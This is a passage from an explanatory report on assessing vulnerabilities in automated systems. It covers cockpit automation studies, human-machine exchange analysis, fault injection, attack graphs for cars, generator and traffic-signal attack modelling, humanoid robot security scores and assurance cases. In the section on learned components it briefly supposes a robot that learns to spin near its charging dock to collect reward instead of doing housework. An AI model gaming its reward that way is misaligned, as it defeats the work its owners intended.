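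Unclear authority can make matters worse. In July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen, Germany. As Feary and Roth recount, an automatic collision-avoidance system gave one crew instructions, and a human air traffic controller almost immediately gave them different ones. The crew followed the controller, who was wrong. Yet studies ten years later found that crews may still disregard the automatic system in some situations, and are sometimes right to. A rule that crews must always follow the system would have prevented the collision, but it would also stop them from disregarding the system when they are right to.

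### Two studies of airliner cockpits

Aviation has the longest record of looking for such weaknesses systematically. On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after the crew and the autopilot had worked against each other. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a team of regulators, NASA staff and university advisers to study how crews and automation interact. The FAA published the team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, in 1996.

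The team covered airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. It drew on accident and incident reports, confidential reports from pilots, research papers, and meetings with airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations. It decided that the usual ways of assessing safety often could not pinpoint weaknesses that might cause an accident, so it also looked at precursors, such as errors and difficulties in training. When the team found a pilot error, it looked for contributing factors in training and in the aircraft's design, operation and regulation.

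The team sorted the vulnerabilities it found into two main groups. The first concerned how crews manage automation. Pilots did not always understand what the automation could do, and they differed over when to switch it on or off in an unusual situation. The second concerned situation awareness, including awareness of the automation's current mode, the terrain and the aircraft's energy. Pilots often described asking what the automation was doing, and the team heard concern about mode awareness for every aircraft type it studied.

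The team made 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament. The aviation journalist Learmount quoted the team as acknowledging that economic pressures discourage safety changes with no strong link to an accident, and as warning that the vulnerabilities could lead to more accidents if nobody acted soon.

Ten years later, the Flight Safety Foundation (2006) reported the launch of a follow-up study, which took until 2013 to complete. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, defined a vulnerability as a characteristic that makes a system or process more likely to break down under particular circumstances. This definition is close to the conditional sense used in risk science.

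The group collected several kinds of evidence because each has a different bias. Accident reports are thorough but describe rare events. Pilots' confidential reports cover many more events, but from the pilot's point of view. The group also used observations of ordinary flights, which include what went right, and interviewed manufacturers, airlines and training organisations about their practices. It then reviewed changes since 1996, made assumptions about future operations, and drew up 28 findings and 18 recommendations.

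Several of the weaknesses were familiar. Pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and were reluctant to intervene. They still confused modes and made errors when programming the flight computer. Their manual flying skills were also vulnerable, notably in recovering from a stall and in handling the aircraft after the automation handed over control. Yet the accident rate was the lowest it had ever been, which the group attributed partly to the automation. A system can therefore become much safer while keeping the same vulnerabilities, if the events that expose them become rarer or people cope with them better.

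The agreement between the two studies is good evidence that these weaknesses persist, although the studies are not fully independent because the second group set out to update the first group's work. Neither list ranks the weaknesses by frequency. The working group's first finding was that pilots frequently reduce risk and that the aviation system relies on this, but it also found that most safety data describe things that went wrong and that very few sources record pilots overcoming a problem. The FAA team had noted that crew error is listed as a major factor in two-thirds to three-quarters of accidents. That figure alone cannot show whether removing pilots would prevent most accidents, because it leaves out the flights on which a pilot prevented one.

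Feary and Roth give an extreme example of what such a designer would lose. When the Fukushima nuclear plant lost power after the 2011 tsunami, its written procedures no longer applied, and the operators powered sensors with car batteries to learn the plant's state.

### From general weaknesses to a particular design

An assessor can use the aviation findings as a checklist, but an entry such as "mode confusion" does not identify the screen or the moment at which the confusion will occur. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for finding such points before a system is built. In engineering, "left shifting" means moving work to an earlier stage of a project.

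They build on earlier work by LaMonica and others, who represented a person and a machine as two linked loops. Each loop has four stages: observe the situation, orient (work out what it means), decide and act. The two loops may run at very different speeds. A machine might complete hundreds of cycles while a person is still orienting. The method has five steps:

1. Draw the activity as a diagram, with one lane for the person and one for the machine, and arrange the actions in each lane as a loop.
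2. Mark every arrow that crosses from one lane to the other. These are the exchanges. Each ends at an "observe" action, because the receiver has to take the information in.
3. Apply a set of general questions to each exchange to find ways in which it could fail.
4. Rewrite each general failure mode in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its possible causes and forward to its effects.

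The general questions come in two sets, which Larwood and colleagues call lenses. The human-intent lens compares what the user does with what the designer intended, and classifies the user's behaviour as use, misuse, abuse or disuse. The machine-behaviour lens has six questions about the system's output. The last column below gives invented examples of failures in a system that recommends the order in which aircraft should land.

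| Property | Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output? | It leaves too small a gap between two aircraft |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | It keeps pushing small aircraft to the back |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same output? | It gives two controllers different orders for the same traffic |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input greatly change the output? | A ten-second delay reshuffles the whole order |
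| Uncertainty | How does it handle and report levels of confidence? | It presents a guess and a measurement as equally certain |
| Robustness | Does it cope gracefully at the edge of its design domain? | It fails when a storm closes a runway |

Larwood and colleagues concentrate on the second, third and fourth steps. For the fifth, they offer a principle but no fixed procedure. Some designs amplify a failure as it spreads, and others damp it. Their example is a light that turns green above 50% and red otherwise, so it flickers when the value hovers around 50%. A designer can damp the flicker with two thresholds, so that the light turns green only above, say, 55% and red only below 45%. If one unstable component feeds another, the instability may grow.

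### The runway example

Larwood and colleagues apply the method to an imaginary airport where an AI system helps air traffic controllers schedule a runway. They took the idea for this example from an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a complex and heavy workload missed a chance to let it land earlier.

In the example, a pilot asks to make an unplanned landing. The controller and the AI each assess the traffic and work out where to fit the aircraft into the landing order. The controller can then follow their own plan or accept the AI's. Several arrows cross between the two lanes, and the analysis follows the one from the AI's recommendation to the controller's observation of it. The controller is only starting to observe at that point, after the AI has already decided.

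Two general failure modes apply to this exchange. The output may be unstable, which in this system means that the recommended order keeps changing. The controller may also be unable to understand the output in time, either because the recommendation makes no sense to them or because it takes too long to work out.

Tracing the incomprehensible recommendation forward leads to the controller's choice between the two plans. Suppose the controller has 40 seconds to decide but needs 25 to make a plan and 30 to check the AI's, so there is no time for both. A controller who has repeatedly received baffling recommendations may stop reading them, which is disuse, and the airport's expensive system then provides no help at the busiest moments. Or the controller may accept the recommendation without understanding it, which is misuse, and any error in it reaches the aircraft uncorrected.

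Misuse can be worse than it looks, depending on what caused the failure. Larwood and colleagues identify two possible causes. The traffic may be at the edge of the conditions the AI can handle, or small changes in the data may keep altering the order. In the first case, the unusual traffic makes the recommendation both harder to understand and more likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI's plan is acceptable 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time in these conditions, while the controller's own plan is acceptable 90% of the time in both. A controller who knew only the overall figures would have good reason to accept the AI's plan when in doubt, but the doubt arises in the unusual conditions, where the controller's own plan is more likely to be acceptable.

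The remedy depends on the cause. The designers could make the system warn the controller when it nears the edge of its operational design domain, or build it to handle a wider range of conditions than they expect. Larwood and colleagues acknowledge that the edge can be hard to detect and that there is no agreed way to validate these domains. For misuse and disuse, they suggest training operators, making displays clearer, paying attention to workplace culture and monitoring how often operators accept recommendations.

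The acceptance rate alone would be weak evidence of how carefully a controller checks the AI's recommendations. If the AI is right 95 times in 100, a careful controller will accept about 95 recommendations, but so will one who rejects five at random. To tell them apart, the airport would have to check which recommendations each rejected.

### Gaps in the exchange analysis

The runway example is an illustration, not a real system, and the published table of failure modes fills in only one of its exchanges. Larwood and colleagues state that the method is not exhaustive, and they report no test of how many failure modes analysts miss. A fair test would have two groups analyze the same design, one with the method and one without, and compare the failure modes they list with the problems controllers ran into in a simulator.

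The most important failure in the example is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. None of the six machine-behaviour questions covers this, so the analysts had to add it from their own knowledge. Adding it is consistent with the method, since Larwood and colleagues encourage others to develop more lenses, but a less experienced team could answer all six questions and overlook the problem.

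Errors of omission are also easy to miss, because the questions examine outputs that arrive. In the doctored road sign example, the delivery robot never asks for help, so the operator has no request to misunderstand. An analyst would find this failure only by asking, for each arrow, what happens if nothing is sent along it.

A diagram with two loops also suits one person and one machine better than an operator with ten robots. Each robot's request may be clear and prompt, so an analysis of that exchange alone would miss the problem that arises when four requests reach the operator at once.

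Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues (2026), in *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure*, deal with part of this by including the operator's condition in the analysis. They compare the same task in three states: normal operation, operation during a cyberattack, and operation during a prolonged attack. Workload, time pressure and fatigue rise from one state to the next. In their scenario, security alerts and ordinary alarms look alike on the operator's screen. This display works well enough in normal operation, but during an attack the alarms multiply, and an overloaded operator may mistake the intrusion for a technical fault and respond late.

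Thron and colleagues then use system-theoretic analysis to connect the operator's error with the danger it creates, and turn the result into a design requirement. In the scenario, the system must make security alerts look distinct and require the operator to acknowledge them. They rank the states by how likely errors are, without estimating probabilities, which is sensible when nobody has the data. But their scenario is also only a demonstration, and they leave tests in real workplaces to future research. As in the ironies Bainbridge described, forced acknowledgement might add to the workload that caused the error.

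### Lawless and the Kabul drone strike

Lawless (2022), in *Risk Determination versus Risk Perception*, locates a team's vulnerability in the dependence of its members on one another. In many teams, such as a cook and a waiter or a pilot and a mechanic, people have different roles and hold different information. Testing each member separately would not show how well they fit together. Lawless applies the same idea to teams of people and machines, and expresses it as a trade-off:

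Δ(structure) × Δ(performance) = c

The first term is uncertainty about the entropy that the team's structure produces, which is roughly the energy the team wastes holding itself together. The second is uncertainty about the entropy the team produces while doing its task. Lawless says the value of the constant c is unknown. He takes the equation to mean that a team whose members fit well wastes little on its structure and can put more into its performance. A team becomes more vulnerable when it ignores how a particular member affects its structure. The signs are more waste, worse performance, or both.

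An assessor could not use this equation to measure a team's vulnerability, because it makes no numerical prediction without a value for c and a way to measure the two terms in a working team. Its interpretation is also inconsistent. Lawless writes that coercion can keep structural entropy low while greatly reducing performance, but under a trade-off, performance should rise. Lawless also writes that a skilled spy inside a team keeps its structural entropy low, so a badly compromised team could look like a well-matched one.

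The main case in the paper is a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 US service members, and the last US forces were about to leave. Before the strike, a US military team spent eight hours tracking a white Toyota Corolla that it believed was carrying a bomb to the airport. Teams planning such strikes usually have days to study a target's routine.

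Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. He found no violation of the law. He attributed the error to mistakes in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). He recommended sharing information better and checking for civilians, especially children. He also recommended a "red team", a separate group that argues against the prevailing interpretation.

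The case supports the general point that a team can fail because of how its members interact. According to Said, many people contributed to the breakdown, and those he interviewed sincerely believed that the car was a threat. But the case is weak evidence for the theory. Said's public findings concern how people interpreted intelligence, not a fault in the drone or its software, and confirmation bias and poor communication explain them without entropy. His full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether another explanation fits better. Like Knight Capital, the case is also a single disaster, so it cannot show how often such failures happen.

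Lawless's second line of evidence comes from the clean-up of US military nuclear waste. A citizens' board at the Savannah River site in South Carolina made decisions by majority vote, while its counterpart at Hanford in Washington State sought consensus. The clean-up went faster at Savannah River, which Lawless attributes to the open disagreement that majority voting allows. This evidence does include a comparison, but of only two sites, which may have differed in many other ways. It also concerns committees of people deciding over years, so it is weak evidence about teams that include a machine.

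The recommendation to use a red team is worth testing separately. In an exercise, researchers could give strike teams the same ambiguous evidence, assign a red team to half of them at random, and count the wrong strikes and missed threats in each group. A red team would be better suited to decisions that allow time for debate. The Kabul team had eight hours, in which a second group could have raised objections. A delivery robot's operator has a few seconds at each crossing, so the company would do better to appoint someone to challenge slower decisions, such as whether to let the robots out after dark.

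## Finding and ranking vulnerabilities in the machine

Anyone arguing against running delivery robots after dark needs to know how they might fail. Each robot has a detector, a route planner, a crossing rule, a data link and dozens of smaller parts, and the company cannot afford to reinforce them all. The most direct way to find out which parts matter is to break them deliberately.

### Breaking one module at a time

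Fault injection means putting a known fault into a system and measuring what changes. In *VAP*, Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024) did this with open-source software for self-driving cars and drones. They injected soft errors, in which radiation or a change in temperature flips a single bit inside a processor. If the program crashes, restarting it solves the problem. A program that keeps running with a wrong number is worse, because a command to slow down can become a command to speed up.

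The researchers flipped a bit in a particular module and compared the software's output with its correct output. The error propagation rate is the share of final outputs that an error affects. The researchers assumed the computer's memory corrected its own errors, so they injected faults only into the processors.

In the car, the modules closest to the wheels were the most fragile. The rate was 20.3% for the module that follows the planned path, 70.8% for the one that smooths the commands and 80.2% for the one that passes them on. Sensing, perception and localisation had lower rates. The pattern was the same in the drone. Faults in its early modules made at most 3.6% of missions fail, and the average for its later modules was more than twice the average for the early ones.

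The early modules handle large amounts of overlapping data, so neighbouring points and the next scan usually outweigh an error in a single laser point. Steering commands have no such overlap, so an error in one goes directly to the wheels.

The most vulnerable module is not necessarily the riskiest, because the error propagation rate, like any vulnerability in Aven's sense, leaves out how often the event, here a flipped bit, happens in each module. The car's camera detector runs for 42.2 milliseconds per cycle and the last module for less than 0.1. If bits flip at a constant rate while a module runs, the detector has at least 420 times as many faults. The last module's error propagation rate is 80.2%. If the detector's were only 5%, a figure invented for illustration, the detector would still cause about 26 times as many wrong outputs (42.2 × 0.05 = 2.11, compared with 0.1 × 0.802 = 0.08).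 However, a wrong steering command may do more harm than a wrong detection.

### What the protection costs

The case for giving the later modules the strongest protection therefore depends mainly on overhead, for which Wan and colleagues have good figures. They propose lightweight software checks for the early modules and duplicate hardware for the later ones. The software check compares each output with recent ones and intervenes if the difference is too large. For the later modules, two processors run the same code, and the system repeats the calculation if it detects a fault. These modules do so little computing that running them twice adds almost no overhead.

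The table compares this mixed scheme with four schemes that protect the whole car in the same way.

| Protection | Error propagation rate | Computing delay | Distance needed to avoid an obstacle | Driving time per charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 164 ms | 5.00 m | 7.74 h |
| Software check everywhere | 24.2% | 245 ms | 5.47 m | 7.20 h |
| Running everything twice | 11.7% | 347 ms | 6.05 m | 6.62 h |
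| Three identical computers | 0% | 164 ms | 5.00 m | 5.59 h |
| Saving and restoring the full state | 0% | 610 ms | 7.56 m | 6.42 h |
| Mixed scheme | 0% | 173 ms | 5.05 m | 7.67 h |

The car keeps moving while it computes, so at the test speed of 5.6 metres per second, every extra 100 milliseconds of delay adds 56 centimetres to the distance it needs.

The software check did badly in the later modules because it flagged correct commands as faults. When a car needs to change its behaviour suddenly, the check may replace the new command with an average of recent ones. Such false alarms accounted for 97.3% of the protection failures in the module that passes on commands. Adding such a check to delivery robots might prevent some rare hardware errors but also weaken some emergency stops.

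On the drone, the mixed scheme reduced mission failures from 12.2% to zero and endurance by only 0.72%. Wan and colleagues conclude that conventional protection burdens small drones more than cars. Their results support this for most of the schemes, but using three identical computers cut the car's driving time by 28% and the drone's endurance by less than 4%, probably because a drone uses most of its energy to stay in the air.

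A rate of 0% applies only to the faults the researchers injected. If none of 1,000 injected faults reached the output, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The experiment also covers only one kind of fault. Duplicate processors that run the same detector on the same glare-filled image will produce the same output and both miss the cyclist.

### From one weakness to the next

Unlike a random bit flip, an intruder can choose a weakness and use it to reach another. An attack graph maps these routes. Its points are parts of the system or levels of access to them, and its lines are the steps an attacker could take between them.

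*Graphical security modelling for Autonomous Vehicles* (Nguyen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) models a car's security in three layers. The top layer shows the car's control units, the small computers that run functions such as steering and lighting. The middle layer shows the components inside each unit. The bottom layer shows the known flaws in each component and whether an attacker needs all of them or only one. Given a description of the car's network, the software draws the possible attack paths and calculates their risks.

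The probability that an attacker exploits a flaw is:

P = P₀ × (1 − d × m)

P₀ is the probability without any defence, d is the chance of detecting the attack, and m is how effective the response is. With P₀ = 0.59, d = 0.8 and m = 0.5, the result is 0.59 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.35. If nobody responds to the alarm, m is zero and the probability stays at P₀.

The next step is to combine the probabilities of individual flaws. In the BMW i3, an attacker could take over the head unit, which runs entertainment and navigation, through one flaw or through two others used together. Each flaw has a 0.46 probability of being exploited successfully. The probability that both flaws in the pair work is 0.46 × 0.46 = 0.21, so the probability that at least one of the two routes works is 1 − (0.54 × 0.79) = 0.57.

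Each component's risk is this probability multiplied by an impact score, which adds possible injuries to the loss of data and control. Nguyen and colleagues add up the risks of a path's components to get the path's risk. This leads to odd results, as three of the BMW's eight paths show. The middle column gives each path's chance of success, which the model defines as the product of the component probabilities.

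| Path | Chance that every step succeeds | Path risk |
|---|---|---|
| Head unit, then doors and wipers | 0.34 | 6.35 |
| Head unit, then its second processor, then doors and wipers | 0.24 | 9.32 |
| Telematics unit (the car's mobile connection), then steering | 0.59 | 9.06 |

The path through the second processor has the highest risk score of the eight, although it is less than half as likely to succeed as the path to the steering and leads to less dangerous equipment. Each component on a path adds to the score, so an extra obstacle for the attacker raises it. Nguyen and colleagues reason that an attacker who compromises more components does more damage, but the attacker has to get through those components to do it. Multiplying each path's chance of success by its worst impact gives 4.1 for the steering and 1.5 for the longer path to the doors, which is a more sensible order.

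The model then adds up the risks of all the paths, which gives 64.83 for the BMW and 38.42 for a Tesla Model S. The higher total does not show that the BMW is more dangerous, because the model includes eight paths for the BMW and six for the Tesla, and it counts the risk of the BMW's head unit five times, once for each path that passes through it. Drawing the same network in more detail could also raise the total. The flaws come from security reports published between 2016 and 2019, so the figures may not describe the software these cars run now.

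A simpler measure in the same model avoids most of these problems. It assumes that every component has one undiscovered flaw and counts how many of these flaws an attacker would need. An attacker has to compromise two components, including the target itself, to reach the BMW's steering and three to reach the Tesla's anti-lock brakes. The count treats easy and difficult flaws alike, but it doesn't depend on guessed probabilities.

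### Paths that end in physical damage

Nguyen and colleagues start from the places where an intruder could get in, while Jamieson (2023), in *HVA_CPS proposal*, works back from the damage. Jamieson's aim is to find "hazardous vulnerabilities", combinations of weaknesses that let an attacker create a danger and disable the protection against it.

In Jamieson's example, a synchroniser brings an electricity generator into step with the grid's voltage before the generator connects. If it connects out of step, large currents twist its shaft, but a protective relay normally disconnects it before any damage occurs. In a 2007 test known as Aurora, engineers destroyed a 28-tonne generator within a minute by repeatedly connecting it out of step. An attacker could destroy the machine by changing both the synchroniser and the relay. Changing only the synchroniser would trigger the relay, and changing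 only the relay would have no effect until something else went wrong.

The analysis has these steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the conditions that can lead to them.
2. Draw the control system, showing which controller sends which commands.
3. Find the hazardous control actions. For each command, consider what would happen if it were missing, present when it should not be, badly timed, or too long or short.
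4. Build a computer model of the network, including its devices, programs, connections and defences, and estimate how long a skilled attacker would need for each step.
5. Have an algorithm generate every sequence of steps from a chosen entry point and search for the quickest ones that cause the hazardous actions.
6. Record each result in a risk log, with the loss it would cause and the least capable attacker who could cause it.

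The standard times in step 4 come from interviews with people who test security by breaking into systems. The search in step 5 uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which repeatedly extends the quickest route found so far.

In the delivery robot example, an attacker has to both send the robots false movement commands and disable their emergency stop. Suppose it takes five days to get into the maintenance server, then two more to send the commands and three more to disable the stop. The quickest route to the first goal alone takes seven days, and to the second, eight. Achieving both takes ten days rather than fifteen, because the attacker only has to break into the server once. The server is what Jamieson calls a choke point. Securing it better would slow down both attacks, while protecting the emergency stop better would slow down only one.

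A model needs a lot of detail to be useful. In an earlier case study, the model for part of a generator's control system had 270 components and about 500 relationships between them. Even with this much detail, the search is exhaustive only within the model. If a technician sometimes connects a laptop that nobody included, the algorithm will never find a path through it. Jamieson's claim that the search can provide evidence that a system has no hazardous vulnerabilities is therefore too strong. Jamieson acknowledges that nobody has yet applied the whole process to a single system, although analysts have tried most of its steps on complex systems and the new step on control actions from a gas network.

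### Combining uncertain evidence

The probabilities and times in an attack graph are often guesses, and some depend on one another. Comert and colleagues combine such estimates for connected vehicles and traffic signals in a Bayesian network. Its nodes include roadside radio units, signal controllers, sensors and attack detection systems.

Part of the network for a traffic signal is small enough to work through by hand. The quality of attack detection affects the roadside unit, which affects the signal controller.

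| Detection at the roadside | Unit slightly affected | Moderately affected | Badly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.468 | 0.162 | 0.370 |
| Strong | 0.994 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

If the signal has a backup sensor, the probability of a high or critical effect on its controller is 0.0006 when the roadside unit is slightly affected, 0.0151 when it is moderately affected and 0.0349 when it is badly affected. With weak detection, the overall probability of such an effect is:

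(0.468 × 0.0006) + (0.162 × 0.0151) + (0.370 × 0.0349) ≈ 0.016

The same calculation with strong detection gives a probability of about 0.0007, so a serious effect on the signal is about 21 times less likely than with weak detection. Without the backup sensor, the probabilities rise to 0.047 with weak detection and 0.003 with strong detection. These calculations simplify the full network by assuming that detection affects the signal only through the roadside unit.

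An analyst can also reason backwards. Suppose half of a city's signals have weak detection and half have strong detection, and one of them is seriously affected. The probability that it has weak detection is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.0007), or about 95%, so a repair crew with no other information should check the signals with weak detection first.

The results are only as reliable as the inputs, most of which Comert and colleagues assumed based on earlier publications and official guidance. To allow for uncertainty, they also drew input probabilities at random and looked at the spread of the results. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average vulnerability of a signal was 0.37 with the backup sensor and 1.19 without it. In a traffic simulation, attacks increased the average delay at a single intersection by 15% with the sensor and 125% without it. In a network of 25 intersections, the increases were 4%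 and 17%.

The backup sensor helps in every version, and this result is fairly solid because it depends less on any one probability. The figure of 0.016 is not a measured rate, so it is not a sound basis for planning a budget. The simulation measured queues and delays, not collisions, so its results can't be used to estimate how many people an attack would injure.

### A score for a humanoid robot

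A buyer who has to choose between robots may want a single number instead of a network. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, offer one for humanoid robots. They searched the research literature, narrowed 530 papers down to 89, and drew from them a list of 39 attacks and 35 defences. They sorted both into seven layers:

- physical, such as motors, power and built-in software;
- sensing and perception;
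- data processing, including the fast calculations that keep the robot balanced;
- middleware, the software that carries messages between modules;
- decision-making;
- applications, such as task scripts and updates;
- the social interface, which handles speech and gestures.

Each attack has a severity, which is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both between 0 and 1. Attacks that don't apply to a particular robot count as zero. Each defence has a strength against each attack and a rating for how fully the robot's makers have implemented it. The product of the two is its effective coverage, e. Several defences combine as follows:

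total coverage = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)…

The final score is the average coverage of all attacks, weighted by severity.

Suppose a robot faces only two attacks, with severities of 0.4 and 0.1. It has two defences against the first attack, one of strength 0.75 that is half implemented (0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375) and one of strength 0.5 that is fully implemented (0.5). Together they cover 1 − (0.625 × 0.5) = 69%. It has no defence against the second attack. The robot's score is (0.4 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5 = 55%.

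Surve and colleagues scored three real robots using public data sheets and documentation. Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot, scored 79.5%. The G1 EDU, from the Chinese company Unitree, scored 48.9%, and SoftBank's social robot Pepper scored 39.9%. Digit did best in decision-making, and the other two did best in their application layers. The weaknesses included poor control over who could send commands to the G1 EDU and the possibility of recording and replaying messages on Pepper.

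The score measures the share of severity that the defences cover, not the amount left over, so a high score does not necessarily mean a low risk. In the example, the amount left over is 0.4 × 0.31 for the first attack plus 0.1 for the second, or about 0.22. If the makers remove the part that the first attack targets, only 0.1 remains. The robot is safer, but its score falls from 55% to 0%. Surve and colleagues also point out that a simpler robot can score higher merely because it lacks certain vulnerable parts. They therefore advise against using the score as a definitive ranking of robots with very different functions, and these three differ a lot.

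Like the parallel formula for a robot and its operator, the formula for total coverage assumes independence. By this formula, ten defences that each stop 20% of attacks would together stop 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But if all ten run on the same computer and an attacker controls it, they may stop no attacks.

The scores for individual layers are also easy to misread, because they show how much a layer's defences help against all 39 attacks, not how well the layer itself is protected. Software that checks a robot's start-up code can do little against a hidden voice command, so it adds little to the physical layer's score even if it protects the hardware perfectly. The decision-making layer has more chances to score well because it has seven of the 35 defences, while the data-processing and middleware layers have four each. The "consistent weakness of the physical layer" that Surve and colleagues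 report may therefore come partly from how they calculate the score.

### Weaknesses that spread between layers

An attack on a sensor can corrupt the robot's estimate of its position and then its decisions. To include such chains, Surve and colleagues estimate how easily trouble passes from one layer to the next:

D = (0.6 × S + 0.4 × E) × (1 − M)

S is how easily the design would let the problem spread, E is the evidence that such problems have spread in practice, and M is how well existing measures block them. With S = 0.8, E = 0.5 and M = 0.25, D is 0.68 × 0.75 = 0.51. Links weaker than 0.3 are ignored.

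In this method, the remaining risk for a chain across three layers is the product of the two links between the layers, the attack's weight, and the share of the attack that each layer's defences fail to cover. If the links are 0.51 and 0.6, the attack's weight is 0.8, and the layers leave 50%, 60% and 80% uncovered, the remaining risk is 0.51 × 0.6 × 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.06.

Digit's risk was 0.113 on the chain from data processing through decision-making to applications, and Pepper's was 0.078 on the chain from sensing through data processing to decision-making. The robot with the best overall score can therefore still have a comparatively weak chain, so it is useful to examine individual chains as well as the total. The same few chains ranked near the top for all three robots, so designers of other humanoids could reasonably check those first.

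Surve and colleagues also report that short chains are more dangerous than long ones. This is a result of their formula rather than a finding about robots, because each extra step multiplies the risk by a number no greater than 1. In the model by Nguyen and colleagues, each extra step adds to the risk, so long paths tend to rank highest. Two assessors who agree on every weakness in the same robot could therefore disagree about which path to block first if they use different models.

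### What a thousand runs can show

Surve and colleagues had to estimate most of their inputs, so they checked how much the estimates affected the scores. They recalculated the scores 1,000 times, each time randomly varying the inputs by up to 25%. Digit's score varied by 3.2 percentage points in either direction, the G1 EDU's by 4.1 and Pepper's by 2.8. The ranges do not overlap, so the order of the three robots doesn't depend on whether an assessor gave a particular defence 0.5 or 0.6.

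This result is useful but weaker than it looks, because random errors mostly cancel out in an average. If 39 equally important inputs each vary independently by up to 25%, their average will typically move by only about 2%. Errors that all point in the same direction do not cancel. For example, a company that publishes detailed documentation makes its defences easy to find, so assessors may rate all of them higher than those of a more secretive competitor. Randomly varying each estimate would not reveal that bias, an attack missing from the list, or a mistake in the formula.

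A score's stability also doesn't show whether it predicts harm. If one robot costs ten times as much as another, varying both prices by 25% will never change their order, but the prices don't show which robot is easier to attack. Surve and colleagues call their simulation a validation, but they also write that no major public cyberattack on a humanoid robot has taken place, so they had no record of harm to compare with the scores. Much of their evidence about attacks comes from other machines, including factory arms, cars and drones. A better test would be to give independent security teams equal time with each robot and compare the scores with what the teams achieved.

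### Whether vulnerability scores predict attacks

Many of these methods get their inputs from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scale that rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Part of the rating is an exploitability score, which depends on how close the attacker has to get, how complex the attack is, what access rights it requires and whether a user has to do something first. Nguyen and colleagues divide this score by its maximum, 3.9, and treat the result as the probability of a successful attack.

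On this reading, two flaws in the BMW's telematics unit have a probability of 1, so an attack on the unit is certain to succeed. But the score doesn't specify a time period, and none of the four attributes concerns whether anyone wants to attack the car. Attackers may ignore an easy flaw in a rare machine for years and work hard to exploit a difficult one in a machine that carries valuable goods.

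A score can put flaws in roughly the right order without being a usable probability. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 flaws for a year and find that attackers exploit 40 of the 600 with high scores (6.7%) and 10 of the 400 with low scores (2.5%). The scores would be informative, since high-scoring flaws were exploited more than twice as often. But an assessor who turned a high score into a probability of 0.7 would overestimate the chance of exploitation about tenfold. Dividing a score by 3.9 to get a probability would need support from an actual study of this kind.

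There is some evidence that a detailed model can predict how hard a system is to break into. Jamieson cites a test of an earlier modelling tool in the same family. Its developers modelled six systems in a cyber defence exercise and predicted how long attackers would need to compromise them. The correlation between the predicted and actual times was statistically significant. This supports using such models to compare the effort that attacks require. The test doesn't show which systems real attackers would choose, because participants in an exercise attack what the organisers give them. Six systems are also too few to show how large the errors might be for other systems.

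Learned components fit these scales especially badly. In one experiment that Surve and colleagues describe, stickers on an object fooled an image detector in 85.9% of video frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors. Distance, light and viewing angle can all affect such a result, but the four exploitability attributes don't include them. Some weaknesses on the humanoid list involve no attacker. A robot that earns a reward for staying active near its charging dock might learn to spin on the spot instead of doing the housework, and rating the access rights required for that makes no sense. The delivery company would learn more about its detector by putting altered signs on a closed street at different times of day and counting how often the robot misreads them.

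## Use in AI assurance

A trial with altered signs would measure how often the delivery company's detector misreads them. The company would still have to decide whether to deploy the robots and justify that decision to an insurer, the city council or a regulator. It can do so in an assurance case, where a vulnerability finding is evidence for or against a specific claim.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assurance scheme for the US Department of Defense. It defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk, within its defined scope and throughout its life. Every assurance case has a top claim that the system will do this. Developers break that claim into smaller ones that they can check, collect evidence for each and submit the argument for review.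 The system counts as assured only when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. Assurance therefore depends partly on what people believe, and reviewers can approve a dangerous system on a bad argument or reject a safe one because its case was argued badly.

### What a finding needs before it can enter the case

A reviewer can't do much with a vulnerability stated only as "operators lose track of the robots when help requests pile up", even if it is true and important. The assessor first has to find the claim it would weaken, such as "the operator notices a failed crossing in time", and then record the evidence on both sides.

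Some counter-evidence directly contradicts the claim, such as a test in which operators missed a third of the failures. Other counter-evidence shows only that the supporting evidence is worthless. For example, if the operators knew which afternoon the test would take place, a perfect score is very little evidence of how they perform on ordinary afternoons.

When a claim looks weak, the team adds a safeguard and tests the system again, because the safeguard has changed it. Any remaining risk needs a named owner who accepts it and has the authority to change what it depends on. The operator would be a poor choice because they don't control how many robots they watch or how the alerts work.

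### The operator notices a failed crossing in time

This claim is still too vague to test. Suppose the company defines a failed crossing as one in which the robot leaves the kerb when a vehicle or cyclist is too close, and "in time" as meaning the robot stops before it reaches the nearest traffic lane. A row of parking bays separates the kerb from that lane, so the robot has to travel 2.8 metres, which takes two seconds at walking pace. The video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, the stop command takes 0.2 seconds to travel back, and the robot takes 0.2 seconds to brake. That leaves the operator 1.3 seconds to see the mistake and press the button.

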